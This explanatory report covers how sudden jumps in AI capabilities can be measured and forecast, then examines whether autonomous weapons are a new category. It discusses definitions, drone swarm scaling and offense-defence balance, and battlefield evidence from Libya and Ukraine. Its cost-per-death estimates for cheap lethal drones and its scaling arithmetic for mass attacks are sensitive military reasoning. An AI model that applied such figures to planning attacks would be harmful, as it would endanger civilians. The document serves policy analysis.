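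The formula also fails when one step is much harder than the others. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on 31 steps but can never do the remaining one, it averages 96% across all 32 steps and never finishes. Once it can do that step 99% of the time too, its chance of finishing rises from zero to 72%. Partial credit would have given little warning, because the average rises by only three points. A tester has to check each step separately to find the one the model can't do.

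### Why a jump in the score can still matter

Partial credit can be useful for forecasting even when it is a poor measure of harm. A burglar who opens every lock but the last steals nothing, and a program with one fatal error does not run. In response to the mirage argument, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) noted in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing in many practical and policy settings. Partial credit can mislead even in arithmetic, since counting wrong digits scores a one-dollar error the same as a thousand-dollar error.

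If a model's success rate per step climbs steadily from 90% to 98%, its chance of finishing a 32-step attack rises from about one in thirty to about one in two. That may be a new ability and even a new category of risk, although progress on each step was gradual. Calling the jump a mirage is reasonable as a description of the graph, but it would mislead the owner of the targeted network about the danger.

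Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Scores began to rise only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. Snell and colleagues saw the same pattern on MMLU and a test of common sense.

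Chance may explain part of why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add, varying the random numbers from which training starts, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the typical result switched abruptly from failure to success.

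The researchers found a similar split in a real language model by resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times. This matters for forecasts because a developer usually trains its largest model only once, so the one model it releases may have or lack an ability even though the odds of gaining that ability can rise smoothly from one generation to the next.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used Pythia, a family of small public models with copies saved throughout training, and examined ten training runs at each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. Each appeared when the model learned an attention pattern,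 which determines which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. In these models, at least, the jumps therefore reflected a specific internal change and were not just a product of how the abilities were scored.

These results suggest that both original positions are too simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump still appears when researchers change the measure, change the prompt, or examine easy and hard questions separately, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. The arithmetic jumps in GPT-3 did not persist under a different measure, but a mechanism does explain the jump in Pythia's handling of repeated sequences.

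### Predicting a jump from smaller models

A sudden jump in ability is less dangerous if people can predict it. The simplest method is to plot small models' scores on a task against their training loss and extend the line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, or jumped. Results also depended on details of the set-up, since scores on one common-sense test improved steadily in one laboratory's experiments and erratically in another's.

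Better methods detect progress before a model gets any answers right. In 2024 Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without that training. In some cases they could predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, showed models an expert's written solution and measured how well the models predicted each token. This form of partial credit let them extend forecasts over an 18-fold increase in computation with about half the error of other methods.

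*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to forecast scores from the records of public models. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But an average over many tasks can hide a badly missed jump on one of them, so this is weaker evidence about sudden abilities than about ordinary progress.

Training loss alone gives little warning of when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that, in toy models, tracking the loss gave 50 training steps of notice, while watching for an internal pattern that the ability depends on gave 975 steps, about 15% of the run.

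The best result so far is from van Adrichem and colleagues, published in November 2026. They made a test gradually easier by giving models more help with each question. In one version the model was given the first part of a worked solution, in another it was given the solution with some words hidden, and in a third a stronger model with access to the solution influenced the tested model's choice of each token. Among small models that scored almost nothing on the original test, scores rose smoothly with the amount of help.

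More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers could fit one S-shaped curve to both. In its simplest form, the predicted score is σ(*aC* + *bH* + *c*), where *C* is the logarithm of the training computation, *H* is the amount of help, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted to the experiment's results. Small models with different amounts of help show how the curve bends. Setting *H* to zero and *C* to the value for a future model predicts that model's score on the original test.

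Their main trial used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Delphi, a series of models built to the same recipe at twelve levels of computation. They fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> calculations. These models solved no more than about 2% of the problems unaided. They then used the curve to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation. That model solved 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Its forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with a tenth of the large model's computation.

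Across five families of models and three tests, the method cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one family, a standard curve based on the two smallest models predicted a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

This is strong evidence that flat, near-zero scores can contain enough information to predict a later rise. But the large models already existed, so the tests checked whether the method would have worked, and only Delphi was a true series built to one recipe. The forecasts also depended on repeated training runs. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs at most sizes, and 10.2 points with the original runs, mostly one per size. One might expect this difference if chance decides when a model learns something. A company can train such a series before it builds its next large model,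 but a government or outside researcher usually can't.

The method also needs a worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending it to long tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not yet tried this on dangerous abilities. A tester could supply the record of an attack that human experts have already carried out, but nobody has a record for an attack that no person has managed or an ability that no one has thought to test.

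## Whether autonomous weapons are a new kind of weapon

The atomic bomb was new because of its physics, but an autonomous weapon can carry the same bullets or explosives as any other weapon. It differs in that people take no part in some stage of the attack, so measuring its power can't show whether it is a new kind of weapon. It is more useful to ask whether each argument for novelty would also apply to a long-range missile or a mine. If it applies equally well to these older weapons, it is not really about autonomy. People fire missiles from a great distance, but someone chooses the target. A mine can kill when its owners are far away, but it stays where they put it.

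### Four steps in an attack

To attack a target, a person or machine must find it, identify it, select it and engage (fire at) it. With a guided missile, a machine does only part of the last step. Under most definitions, a weapon is autonomous if a machine also selects the target.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the official US definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the wording is almost the same as in 2012, but the Pentagon deleted "human" before "operator".

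A United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has drafted a similar definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. An earlier draft mentioned only selecting and engaging. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists "identify" among the most debated issues of one week of talks, and the GGE's chair later put the word back. Including it could narrow the definition, since a weapon might fall outside it if a person identifies the target and the machine selects and engages it.

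Both definitions depend on what a weapon does, not how it works. Neither mentions AI, so a weapon with 1940s electronics can qualify. A weapon that attacks only objects can also qualify under the UN text.

The UN text and the Pentagon's definitions could classify the same drone differently. Suppose an officer tells a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The officer has chosen the kind of target, but the drone picks the tank. The UN text counts this as autonomous, and the chair confirmed that reading at a later session, according to a United Nations transcript. The Pentagon has a separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which can engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how far that phrase extends, and suggests that it might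 cover a drone that uses computer vision to pick out a particular formation.

Another difficulty is that a person can be present without exercising any judgement. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that "human in the loop" used to imply hands-on remote control but increasingly describes someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of why the machine picked that target.

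### Older weapons that select their own targets

Several weapons in service for decades already meet part or all of the definition.

| Weapon | What people decide | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | The exact target | The missile flies to it |
| Homing torpedo | Roughly where the enemy ship is | The torpedo steers towards the sound of a ship |
| Mine | Where to lay it | It explodes when something sets it off |
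| Phalanx ship defence gun | When to switch it on | The gun finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles |
| Harpy loitering munition | Which area to search, for enemy radars | It circles until it detects a radar, then crashes into it |
| Armed drone that hunts people | Which area to search, and for whom | It finds, recognises and attacks them |

Homing torpedoes date from the Second World War, as Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) note in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. In the late 1950s the United States began using SAGE, a computer network for air defence. According to CNAS (2021), a research institute in Washington, SAGE combined signals from many radars, tracked each aircraft and showed operators which defences could reach it. The operators gave the order to attack, but later versions could send updates straight to the weapons. Dozens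 of countries now protect their warships with guns that can find, track and fire on targets by themselves. A survey in 2017 found 49 deployed weapons that could select and attack targets without an operator.

A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle, but it did not allow the weapons to select people as targets.

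Autonomous weapons are not new in function, but what they can attack has changed more recently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Israeli Harpy as the main loitering munition in service until about 2015. Since then, 16 countries have produced at least 24 models, and at least 14 of those models have specifications suggesting that they can follow and attack an individual person.

People are much harder to identify correctly than radars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar distinction among objects in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which points out that a tank is always a military target, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. People are harder still. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) observes that a weapon would have to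 tell a rifle from a rake, and that even a man with a rifle may be a farmer.

The danger an autonomous weapon poses also depends on whether it can move. South Korea placed an automated gun turret, the SGR-A1, in the strip of land that separates it from North Korea, where hardly any civilians go. Kallenborn imagines the same sort of turret on the Antarctic sea ice, where it would threaten almost nobody until someone gave it wheels and it reached a research station. People can avoid a mine by staying out of the minefield, but a weapon that both selects targets and moves is not confined to one area.

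### The number of people an attack needs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, mainly argues that they turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want", as he said when explaining *Slaughterbots*, the 2017 film he helped to make. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, develops the point in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He argues that deaths from guns, tanks and aircraft rise roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, whereas one person with autonomous weapons could cause many deaths without commanding an army.

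Suppose a commander wants thousands of armed drones to attack within ten minutes, and each operator can handle only one drone at a time.

| What the operators do | Time per drone | Operators for 10,000 drones | Operators for 100,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly each drone throughout | 10 minutes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Check each target and approve it | 30 seconds | 500 | 5,000 |
| Press "go" on a target the software has picked | 1 second | 17 | 167 |
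| Set the area and kind of target once | None | A handful | The same handful |

Most of the reduction in human labor happens before people are removed entirely from the decision to attack. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each target can approve 20 in ten minutes, while one who only presses a button once per second can approve 600. A rule that requires human approval therefore limits the size of an attack only if it also requires enough time to think. Kallenborn considers one operator per drone infeasible for tens or hundreds of thousands of drones, and the US Air Force already struggles to staff its drone units. About a third of the operators in one set of focus groups showed signs of burnout.

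Other people still have to build the drones, charge them, load them and move them within range. But they do this before the attack, and need not know about it or agree to it.

A long-range missile already needs no operator in flight, so a small crew can launch many of them. But missiles are expensive, and somebody has to supply the location of every target, which is impractical for thousands of people moving around a city. Mines don't require anyone to locate the victims, but they only harm people who come to them. The scaling argument therefore does depend on autonomy, because it applies only to weapons that go out and recognise their own targets.

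It also depends on price. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone that can fly alongside crewed fighters, has a range of 3,000 miles and costs $2 million to $5 million. Ten thousand of them would cost $20 billion to $50 billion, so no government could launch as many as it wanted, even if the drones needed very few operators. Aguirre describes a much smaller drone that carries a single lethal charge and costs $100 in mass production. If half of these drones each kill one person and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million.

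Aguirre suggests that the 200,000 drones in this example might fit into a 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves a third of a litre for each drone, the volume of a drinks can, with no room for packing or launchers. That seems optimistic, but needing five containers would hardly weaken the argument. The assumed price and 50% success rate matter more, and Aguirre presents both as estimates for near-future technology.

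### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, examined the comparison with weapons of mass destruction in more detail in a study for a US Air Force research centre. He defines a swarm as drones that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another, rather than many drones that people coordinate. The US government alone has used twenty definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so he asked instead why people put nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a class of their own. He found three reasons: the harm they can do, the difficulty of sparing civilians, and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation.

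Kallenborn argued that a swarm can exceed any threshold of harm, because its owner can always add more drones. Ten thousand drones with large bombs would cause mass destruction by any standard, but so would 10,000 ordinary bombers. The 1945 raid on Tokyo used fewer than 300 bombers. Kallenborn rejects definitions that rely only on the amount of destruction, because they would include any large enough explosive.

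Kallenborn's argument depends mostly on the second reason. When people choose the targets, he writes, a swarm is morally no different from any other long-range munition. He calls armed swarms weapons of mass destruction only if they move and choose targets by themselves, because such swarms could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. This is a claim about the technology of 2020, and he accepts that it could change. He quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought in 2012 that machines might be able to make this distinction to a limited degree, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, thinks robots could eventually do better than soldiers, since a robot can wait to be sure instead of firing to protect itself. Computer vision has improved much faster than Sharkey expected, though recognizing a rifle is still easier than judging whether the person holding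 it is trying to surrender.

Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. He expects autonomous weapons to be good at telling people apart, which he thinks makes them more likely to be used. An attacker could select victims by face, uniform or ethnic group, spare children to ease his conscience, and capture a city with its buildings intact. Better recognition would weaken Kallenborn's case for a new category and strengthen Aguirre's. Kallenborn partly shares Aguirre's worry, since he thinks a particularly vicious government might want swarms for genocide.

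Swarms fail his third test because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, so defenders don't need vaccines or protective suits. One inventory listed 537 products for stopping aerial drones. This is partly why he expects swarms to be effective against crowds and infantry but unreliable as a deterrent. An enemy that believes it can stop most of a swarm will fear it less than a nuclear missile.

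Asking, as Brodie did, how many hits a city can absorb leads to a similar answer. If defenders stop 96% of a swarm that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, about 4,000 die. That would be a terrible attack, but the defence would have saved most of the city. Like nuclear weapons, swarms need few people to operate them, but each weapon that gets through does much less damage.

### Escalation, consent and responsibility

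Another argument is based on speed. Commanders want their own weapons to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behavior. Aguirre expects that when autonomous weapons fight one another, designers will face pressure to make them fast and hard to anticipate, and a minor clash could grow before anyone had time to stop it. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in roughly 36 minutes. They add that the danger could be greater in war, because no authority above both sides can enforce a halt.

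This argument depends on removing people from the decision to fire. It doesn't apply to a mine or to a missile that waits for a human order. Ship defence guns already work at machine speed, but they shoot only at things approaching the ship, which limits how far a mistake can spread. The danger comes from letting offensive weapons fire without a human decision too.

How much autonomous weapons would raise the risk of nuclear war is unknown. Aguirre cites estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, they would add between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths, far more than the number of lives they could save by replacing soldiers. But the tenth is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that even a small effect would matter.

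Autonomous weapons might also make it politically easier to go to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers will face less opposition at home and start more wars. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even then, the problem gets worse as the weapons improve, because better weapons can replace more soldiers. The argument is plausible, but most of it also applies to long-range missiles and remotely piloted drones, because it depends on keeping soldiers off the battlefield, whether or not people still decide what to attack. It therefore describes an increase in a known danger, although autonomous ground vehicles could extend that danger to tasks that missiles can't do, such as occupying a town.

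A related argument concerns soldiers' consent, since some refuse to fire on civilians. Aguirre argues that a weapon able to refuse orders might refuse the wrong ones, but one that always obeys removes a barrier to atrocities. Missiles weakened this barrier long ago, since their crews are small and never see the victims. But a missile can't search a neighbourhood for particular people, a task that until now has required many willing soldiers or police. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for their consent, and losing that safeguard is one of the better reasons to expect a new category of risk.

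Responsibility is less clear. Aguirre asks who is at fault if a weapon programmed to follow the laws of war breaks them. In 2026 ThePrint reported from the talks in Geneva that some participants want new rules to fill such gaps, because existing law places duties on states and individuals and not on machines. The draft from the GGE on LAWS keeps responsibility with people and governments throughout. The comparison with mines supports that approach. A soldier who lays a mine doesn't know whom it will kill, yet nobody would hold the mine responsible, so the absence of a human at the moment of death does not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

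The hard case is a commander who took reasonable care with a weapon that then did something nobody foresaw. This is more likely with machine learning than with a mine. Gill explains in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* that these systems learn things from their training data that are not always apparent to the programmers. The draft UN text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. That would close much of the gap if testing can identify those weapons.

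Many people object to any machine deciding to kill. Aguirre calls it "a deep moral error" to delegate the decision to take a human life. Maas and colleagues describe a version of the objection based on human dignity, which would apply even to weapons that complied with the law. But a mine also kills without anyone deciding that this particular person should die. The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

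A mine doesn't distinguish between people, while a recognition system sorts them into those to kill and those to spare. This difference isn't obviously for the worse, since a mine that spared children would be better than one that didn't. The moral objection may well be right, but it doesn't show that the weapon is new.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

People who doubt that autonomous weapons are a new category can point to the table of older weapons, in which each handles a little more of the attack than the last. Maas and colleagues describe a spectrum running from automatic to autonomous. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had chaired the UN expert group, asked whether AI-enabled weapons were a break from the past. He noted that Tomahawk missiles and Phalanx guns had been delivering force remotely and automatically for decades, and thought the prospect of losing human control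 might eventually set AI weapons apart. He also described autonomy as something that spreads through existing weapons instead of arriving as separate systems that inspectors can count.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a sharp line, but a weaker reason to deny that the two ends of the spectrum differ. The tools for making fake sexual images also improved in modest steps, and the last step still defeated a defence that had worked against the earlier ones. Similarly, a drone that hunts people may be a small engineering step from the Harpy but make a very large difference to people who live in the area it searches.

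Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how armed forces adopt new technology, makes a different case for continuity. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which enable many things, including weapons, but are not weapons themselves. On this view, asking whether AI is the next atomic bomb makes little sense. Horowitz expected most military applications to be away from the battlefield, in areas like logistics and training. One American program for planning transport during the 1991 Gulf War supposedly repaid thirty years of government investment in AI by itself.

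Horowitz's comparison of AI to the combustion engine is sensible for AI as a whole. However, a general-purpose technology can lead to a specific weapon that is new in an important way. The combustion engine, for example, made the long-range bomber possible, which gave armies a new way to attack cities. Horowitz's view is therefore a good answer to people who treat all military AI as one revolutionary weapon, but not to Russell or Aguirre, who are worried about cheap drones that kill people.

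### Attack and defence as numbers grow

Defences may also adapt. Kallenborn lists lasers, machine guns, microwaves that damage electronics, radio jamming, other swarms, and nets. But jamming works by cutting the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) notes that it isn't effective against drones that don't need the link. This gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy even if they would prefer to keep people in control.

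Better tactics can help defenders regain some of their lost advantage. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) simulated one group of drones defending valuable targets against another. When the defenders planned for an enemy that would respond intelligently, their estimated chance of a successful defence against evasive attackers rose from 94.6% to 96.8%. In the simulation, this removed about two fifths of the failures without new hardware.

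*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether such gains can keep up with larger attacks by considering what happens when both sides increase their forces in the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that doubling both sides' forces can change who wins, whereas most earlier writers had assumed that the balance depends only on the ratio between them.

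The main example is a ground invasion across a border with ten crossings. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few crossings. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fit at one crossing. Defenders have an advantage, so an attacker needs more than twice the local force to break through. Even when the two armies are equal in size, the number of attackers who get through depends on how large the armies are.

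| Size of each army | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 units |
| 2 units | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 units |
| 4 units | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 units |
| 5 units | 0.5 | 5 | None |

When two opposing armies both grow, the attacker benefits first and the defender later. A small defending army leaves gaps, and a larger attacking force can push more troops through them. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every crossing, the attacker can no longer concentrate enough force anywhere to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of searching for unknown software flaws, because a defender who finds nearly all of them leaves few for an attacker to find.

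Missiles probably don't follow this pattern. When *A* missiles attack a ship defended by *D* interceptors, the expected number of hits on the ship is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>, where *P* is the probability that an interceptor hits its missile and *Q* is the probability that a surviving missile hits the ship. With one interceptor per missile, a 90% chance of interception and every surviving missile hitting the ship, ten missiles score one hit on average and a hundred score ten. At this ratio, adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors always increases the expected number of hits. An unlimited supply of interceptors might form a solid wall around the ship, but they would get in one another's way.

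Drones fall somewhere in between. Drones used for defence can hover in one place, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn, so they might fill the airspace around a target in a way that missiles can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". They expect larger swarms to favour attackers at first, and warn that their analysis matters less if guns turn out to be a better defence than other drones.

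Later simulations support the idea of a threshold. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) tested 1 to 70 defending drones against 50 attackers. As the number of defenders increased, the outcome changed sharply from failure to success. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found a similar threshold in the range of the defenders' weapons. Below it, the attacking swarm was as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger. All the formulas for losses in that model were smooth, so the jump came from how the two sides interacted. Similarly, steady gains on each step can produce a sudden rise in completed 32-step tasks.

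These results weaken the argument that cheap drones are only more of the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that technology can shift the balance by creating a new form of conflict, changing an existing one, or increasing the quantity of forces on both sides. They think people have neglected the effect of quantity. Even if an autonomous drone were just a small, slow missile, a million of them could make an old defence useless.

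The threshold also depends on what needs protecting. In the invasion model, defending ten times as many places takes ten times the force. A navy might fill the sky around one warship, but defending everyone in a city would be much harder. Further growth could therefore start to favour defenders of military targets long before it favours defenders of civilians, if it ever does.

### Mass killing and global catastrophe

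A new category of risk need not be global. Maas and colleagues, who study threats to humanity as a whole, define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. In 2023 they judged autonomous weapons unlikely to cause one in the near term.

One of their reasons is that governments have alternatives. They compared Aguirre's figure of $40 million for 100,000 deaths with estimated costs of $4.9 million for a US nuclear bomb and $48.5 million for a Minuteman missile with three warheads. Neither nuclear figure includes development costs or everything needed to use the weapons, but a country that already has a nuclear arsenal would save little by switching to drones. For countries and armed groups that can't get nuclear material, however, drones may be the only affordable way to kill on that scale.

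They also doubted that anyone could make enough drones. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade, although consumers bought about five million drones in 2020. The military forecast is now badly out of date, since Ukraine alone has been making millions of drones a year. Most of those have human pilots, and few resemble the tiny autonomous weapons in Aguirre's example, but manufacturing capacity no longer looks like the main obstacle.

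The difficulty of delivering the drones is a better reason for doubt. Small drones have short ranges and can carry little, so an attacker would have to bring huge numbers of them close to many cities unnoticed, then overcome whatever defences remained after the first attack. Kallenborn thinks a swarm could match the destruction at Hiroshima or Nagasaki but not that of most modern nuclear weapons. In a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn still calls swarms weapons of mass destruction but notes that they need a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to attacks on the information they rely on.

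Maas and colleagues left some cases open, including drones that deliver biological or chemical weapons and governments that use autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide. Such a government would not face several of the usual obstacles. It would already control the territory, so it could deliver the drones over months or years, and its victims would have no air defences. It would also need far fewer people willing to take part.

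## Predictions about autonomous weapons and the battlefield record

Many of the people who warned about autonomous weapons also predicted how armies, governments and terrorists would use them. Some of those predictions are more than ten years old, and we can now compare them with a good deal of evidence from the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used drones in enormous numbers.

### The 2015 open letter

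More than 34,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers announced at a conference that July. Its example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and any drone for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The letter makes six claims about the future:

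- Autonomous weapons will be feasible within "years, not decades".
- They will be a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. (The letter attributes this description to others.)
- If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
- They need no rare or expensive raw materials, so they will become cheap and all significant military powers will be able to mass-produce them. They will be "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
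- They will reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.
- They will be ideal for assassinations, destabilising countries, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.

Only the claim about feasibility has anything like a deadline. The letter calls the arrival of these weapons on the black market "only a matter of time", so their absence by any given date would not prove it wrong. The claim about assassination and ethnic killing is about what the weapons would be good for, and it could be true even if nobody ever used them that way.

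### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. A salesman in the film promises that a $25 million order can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. At Anthony Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death, $25 million of drones would kill about 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000. The charge was realistic. A Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram version on a model head in April 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

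Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article promoted by his institute, CNAS (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but rejected four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work against them, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues from the Future of Life Institute published a reply in January 2018, which bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length.

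In their reply, Russell and his co-authors noted that the Switchblade, an American drone designed to kill people, had a 60-centimetre wingspan and was already in mass production. They thought anyone could easily turn it on civilians, despite Scharre's distinction between weapons for use against soldiers and weapons for use against civilians. The drone still needed a pilot and a working radio link. Once it no longer did, they wrote, one operator could launch thousands, and production would "ramp up dramatically".

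Scharre listed ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and said that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. The reply compared this confidence with Britain's experience in the Blitz. After nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties against its cities, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, which was worse than at the start. The example shows how long a defence can take to work, but it stops in 1941. By August 1944, British defenders could stop nearly all the V-1 flying bombs on a good day. Britain's experience fits the reply's view early in the war and Scharre's by the end, and a great many people died in between.

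Scharre and Russell's group disagreed less about terrorists than it first appears. They differed mainly over whether military-grade autonomous weapons would reach the black market. Scharre thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds, but he doubted that they could get military-grade weapons in large numbers. Russell and his co-authors expected factory-made micro-drones to cost less than an AK-47. They noted that ISIS had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough to buy millions of the drones if they were on the black market.

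Others agreed with the film. In Lawfare, one engineer outlined a rough design that fitted the computer, motion sensors and cameras for such a drone into a package the size of a sugar cube. Russell restated the prediction, telling Breaking Defense (2019) that he worried much less about robotic tanks, which cost about $9 million each, than about "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

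For several years, the best-known possible attack by an autonomous weapon was in Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, near Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting in a report to the Security Council, which it submitted with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

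The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage that drew attention. In it, the panel reports that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, and by other loitering munitions. According to the panel, the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

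The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. The passage describes how the drones had been programmed but does not show that they found their own targets that day. According to KPBS (2021), the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously or under manual control. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the report does not confirm that such systems killed anyone.

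According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, the drone findings took up very little of a 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment on them. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports the manufacturer's denial, which is weak evidence against the panel's findings because the company had good reason to deny the capability and had advertised the drone's machine learning. An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish that one took place.

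### Finishing an attack after the signal is lost

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but most of it concerns a more modest function called target lock. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a pilot often loses the picture in the last seconds before impact. Many Ukrainian drones now have target lock to deal with this. The pilot finds and marks a target on the screen, and software then follows it in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

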